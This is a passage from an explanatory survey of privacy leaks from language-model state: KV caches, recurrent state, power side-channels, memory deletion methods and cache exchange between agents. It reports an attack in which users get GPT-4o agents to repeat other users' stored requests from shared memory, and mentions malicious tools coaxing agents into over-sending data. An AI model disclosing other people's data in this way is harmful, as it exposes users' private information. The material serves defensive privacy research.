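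The histories were shorter than 950 tokens. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) tested longer ones on Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with both recurrent state and a KV cache. Immediately after the model read a record, its recurrent state typically differed by 30.8% from what it would have been without the record. After 4,096 more tokens, the difference was still 4.5%. This shows that later text hadn't completely overwritten the record, though what remained may not be enough to recover it.

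Fu and colleagues also tested whether the recurrent state affects later answers. They used pairs of conversations with the same public text but different hidden rules. Just before the next user message, they copied the recurrent state from the first conversation into the second, leaving the second's KV cache in place.

In all 384 pairs, the model's scores shifted towards the answer required by the copied conversation's rule. The average shift was 1.81 logits, which multiplies the odds of that answer over the original one by $e^{1.81} \approx 6.1$. Copying a conversation's state back into itself changed nothing. Fu and colleagues measured the change in scores, not how often the model gave a different answer.

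### Reading the state through power use

A computer's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it processes. Fu and colleagues built a circuit that reads the model's recurrent state, which is one part of the model's work, and measured the circuit's power draw. The circuit carries out the same steps in the same order for everyone, and in the strictest test the private state was the only input that varied.

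Fu and colleagues used the power measurements to identify one private fact for 49 of 64 new people and another for 42. When the circuit read public data instead, the numbers fell to 18 and 15, close to the 16 expected from guessing. The attacker needs measuring equipment next to the machine and many repetitions. The researchers measured 100 complete reads per person and repeated each part of a read 64 times. They used a slow experimental circuit, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a commercial AI chip.

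A second attack requires only a program that can read the power draw of a shared graphics card. Fu and colleagues tested it on a mixture-of-experts version of Granite, in which the private recurrent state influences which experts process later text, even if that text is public. They ran the victim's session in a batch with 15 copies of a known public session. The batch took longer the more experts the victim's session needed beyond those the public session used, and the card's power draw showed when the batch finished.

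The researchers used these times to estimate the ages of 60 synthetic authors. When only the recurrent state came from the private history, the average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years both for guessing the median and for a control without private state. This shows that the signal came from the recurrent state. When they used complete saved sessions, as a real service would, the average error was 9.6 years, only 1.7 years better than guessing the median.

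Fu and colleagues write that an attacker could recover an attribute "from parent power alone", meaning the power of the whole card. But in the test with complete sessions, the attacker could also repeatedly add text to the victim's session, without seeing its contents or answers. The attacker also needed sessions with known contents for calibration. An operator can stop this attack by restricting access to the power readings, as Nvidia recommended for partitioned graphics cards after earlier research.

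### Why a cached passage can contain an earlier name

In the *KV-Repurpose* test, a model that received only the cache of a passage had three attempts to reproduce the family name that came before the passage. It succeeded for 35 of 100 names. When the developers built the cache without the name, the model produced none of them, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

From the second layer on, attention makes each token's key and value depend on all earlier text, so the passage's cache entries carry a trace of the name. Deeper layers can strengthen this trace and spread it to other tokens. When the model later reuses the cache, it can pick up the trace by attending to the passage's entries, even though the name's own entries are gone.

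The 35% probably overstates the risk for an ordinary passage. As *KV-Repurpose* describes the prompts, the saved part seems to have ended with a request to recall the name, which would make the model more likely to copy the name into those positions. The developers didn't test less predictable secrets, such as account numbers.

The leak arises when a service reuses a passage's cached entries after different text. Ordinary prefix caching avoids it because the server reuses those entries only when the text before the passage is the same, including the name.

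### Removing a fact from a cache or recurrent state

Later cache entries contain traces of earlier text, so deleting a passage exactly requires recomputing everything after it. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that require less computation: removing the passage's entries and moving the later ones forward, telling the model to ignore the passage, and recomputing only 15% of the text after it. None worked reliably.

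The paper's own method, KVEraser, replaces the deleted entries with artificial ones that a trained add-on generates to counteract the passage's influence. In a test with two numbers hidden in a long text, the model almost always ignored the deleted number and gave the remaining one, just as it did after a full recomputation. When the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser took 29.6% longer, while full recomputation took 17.6 times as long.

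KVEraser changes the model's answers but leaves all later cache entries unchanged, so traces of the erased text remain in them. This may be enough to stop a misleading document from affecting answers, but it is unsuitable for removing a secret if someone might analyse a copy of the cache.

Ramesh compared several ways to delete a record from Kimi Linear, using 40 artificial conversations. He first asked the model for the deleted value. He then tested the methods against an attacker who already suspected the right value and could see the probability the model assigned to it.

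| Method | Model gives the exact value | Attacker detects the record |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Telling the model to forget | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hiding the record's KV entries | 0 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Hiding the entries and subtracting the record's effect | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Going back to an earlier state and replaying the rest | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Record never stored | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

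The last row shows the attacker's false alarms. Hiding the KV entries stopped the model from stating the value, but the attacker could still get some information about it from the recurrent state.

Subtracting the record's effect sounds exact but isn't. At each token, the recurrent state $M$ changes according to

$$M_t = M_{t-1}A_t + b_t,$$

where $A_t$ determines what happens to the old state and $b_t$ is what the new token adds. Ramesh gives an example in which the state is a single number. It is 2 with the record and 1 without it, so the saved difference is 1. If the next token adds 1 when the record is present and 0 when it isn't, the states become 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 gives 2, when it should give 1.

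The error arises because the record changed how the model processed later text. Ramesh proves that subtraction is exact only if all these later changes cancel out. In his tests with 4,096 tokens after the record, subtraction reduced the remaining difference only from 4.5% to 4.4%. Subtraction combined with hiding the KV entries still lowered detection to the false-alarm rate, but 40 conversations are too few to rule out a small leak.

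After replay, the complete stored state exactly matched one that had never included the record in all 80 conversations where Ramesh compared them. Replay requires a state saved before the record was added, and it takes longer for earlier records. In a conversation with 128 records, deleting the oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as starting again (6.77 seconds). Saving the state less often reduced storage from 5.22 to 0.36 GiB but raised the average replay time from about 3.5 seconds to an estimated 3.9 seconds.

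Replay also leaves the later messages unchanged, so if the assistant repeated Alice's door code in one of its answers, replaying that answer puts the code back into the state.

### Notes that outlive the message

An attacker can read a model's written notes without a special attack because they are stored as text. Ameur and colleagues had language models write notes from long conversations containing planted secrets, then deleted the messages with the secrets and gave an attacker all the stored files and the current encryption keys. With the largest model they tested, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each item had its own encryption key and the system destroyed the key for the deleted message, the attacker still recovered 67, mostly because the model had copied the secrets into its notes.

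Even deleting a memory can leave its text in storage. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deletion from designs that only make a memory less likely to be retrieved while some version of it stays in storage.

Ameur and colleagues propose a system called Linera that ties each note's encryption key to its sources. If the model saw messages with keys $k_1, \dots, k_m$ when it wrote a note, the note's key is

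$$k_{\text{note}} = H(k_1, \dots, k_m, r),$$

where $H$ is a one-way function and $r$ is a secret value specific to the note. Destroying one message's key makes every note derived from that message unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them. In the same test, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The guarantee doesn't cover another message that repeats the secret, or copies that someone made in readable form before the deletion.

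Linera treats everything the model saw as a source, because nobody can be sure which parts influenced a note. As a result, it also deletes harmless notes. If users delete a random share $p$ of their messages, a note written from $f$ messages survives with probability about $(1-p)^f$. With 1% of messages deleted, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, but one based on 150 only 22% of the time.

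The measured losses were close to this rule, at 3.8% of notes when the model saw four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions together with earlier summaries. The service can rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, which takes another model call for each affected session.

A model can also infer a deleted secret from messages that never state it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 fictional secrets and spread hints about them over long conversations. One secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife, which a reader could work out from separate remarks about the contract, the owner and the marriage. After the researchers deleted the message stating each secret and everything derived from that message, a model given the remaining hints still identified 85% to 99% of the secrets in a multiple-choice test.

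This rate is high largely because the researchers made sure the hints were sufficient. The cleanup attempts are more informative. The assistant's own model could delete ten more messages from a list of 20 search results. Deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to make any secret unrecoverable, but 39% to 76% of secrets remained recoverable, mainly because the search often missed the relevant hints.

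An assistant's failure to answer is also weak evidence that the information is gone from its memory. In the simplest memory system Zhang and colleagues tested, the assistant answered only 8% to 11% of the questions after this clean-up. The same model answered 41% to 46% when given the surviving hints directly, though an intruder would have to find those hints first.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 requests to forget something. No system handled more than 1.5% of the requests correctly from start to finish. The test is strict because it also checks whether a system keeps unrelated facts, can learn similar new ones and resists attempts to extract the deleted information. Some systems left that information extractable, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

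### When someone simply asks the agent

Some agents keep one memory for all their users and look up similar past requests to use as examples. The server puts these examples into the prompt as ordinary text, and another user can try to get the model to repeat them. This attack doesn't require access to any cache, recurrent state or power readings.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested it on two agents built on GPT-4o, each with 200 stored requests. With 30 messages, the attacker obtained 50 of the stored requests from a medical-records agent and 26 from a shopping agent. The agents had retrieved only 55 and 27 different requests in response to those messages, so they revealed nearly everything they retrieved. Newer models may refuse more often, but the experiment shows why protecting a shared memory shouldn't depend on the model refusing.

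Giving each user a separate memory prevents this attack, because other people's records never enter the prompt. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a leak that separate memories don't prevent. An agent may include a user's memories in the data it sends to an outside tool, such as a booking service, and a malicious tool can try to make it send more. An agent therefore also needs limits on what it may send to each tool.

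### When agents exchange caches

Agents that use the same model can pass each other their KV caches instead of written messages. According to *KVMARK* (2026), this transfers information from every layer and can improve accuracy on mathematics and programming tasks. But the sender also passes on information that it would have left out of a written message.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) mentions a medical design in which hospitals keep patients' records on their own machines and exchange compact pieces of KV cache. These pieces may still reveal parts of the records, since Asif and colleagues recovered private inputs from unprotected caches.

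Their defence, LCGuard, alters each cache before an agent sends it. They trained it against a decoder that tries to reconstruct the private input. In tests with Qwen and Gemma models, it lowered the attack's success rate from 0.87–0.90 to 0.21–0.26. In one of these tests, the agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding noise instead lowered it to 0.29 and protected the inputs less well.

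At least a fifth of the attacks therefore still succeeded, and a decoder that LCGuard didn't encounter in training might do better. Protection was weaker when Asif and colleagues trained LCGuard for each agent separately, because an attacker could combine information from several caches. Using different models for the sender and receiver isn't a reliable solution either, since *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) reports that prompt reconstruction still works after software has converted a cache for another model.

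### Recording, sharing and deleting saved state

An operator can reliably delete derived data only if the system has recorded where the data came from. For a note, that record has to include all the text the model saw while writing the note. For a KV cache or recurrent state, it has to include everything the model had processed up to the point when the state was saved. Labeling saved state "product manual" is misleading if the model processed a customer's name before the manual.

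The same record can determine who may reuse the data. Fu and colleagues recommend protecting recurrent state as strictly as the prompt that produced it, and clearing or recomputing it at the end of a session. Their graphics card experiment also suggests that permission to continue someone's session is a form of access, even if the service hides the answers. If several customers need the same document, the operator can build the document's cache from only its text and public instructions.

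When Alice deletes her message, the service also has to delete the notes derived from it and every cache or recurrent state saved after the model read it. The service can then check the remaining messages for the door code and rebuild what it needs from them and a state saved before the message. If a cache expires within minutes, discarding all of it may be simpler. Operators should test the procedure by comparing the rebuilt state with one that never included the message, since an assistant can stop repeating the code while its saved state still contains traces of it.
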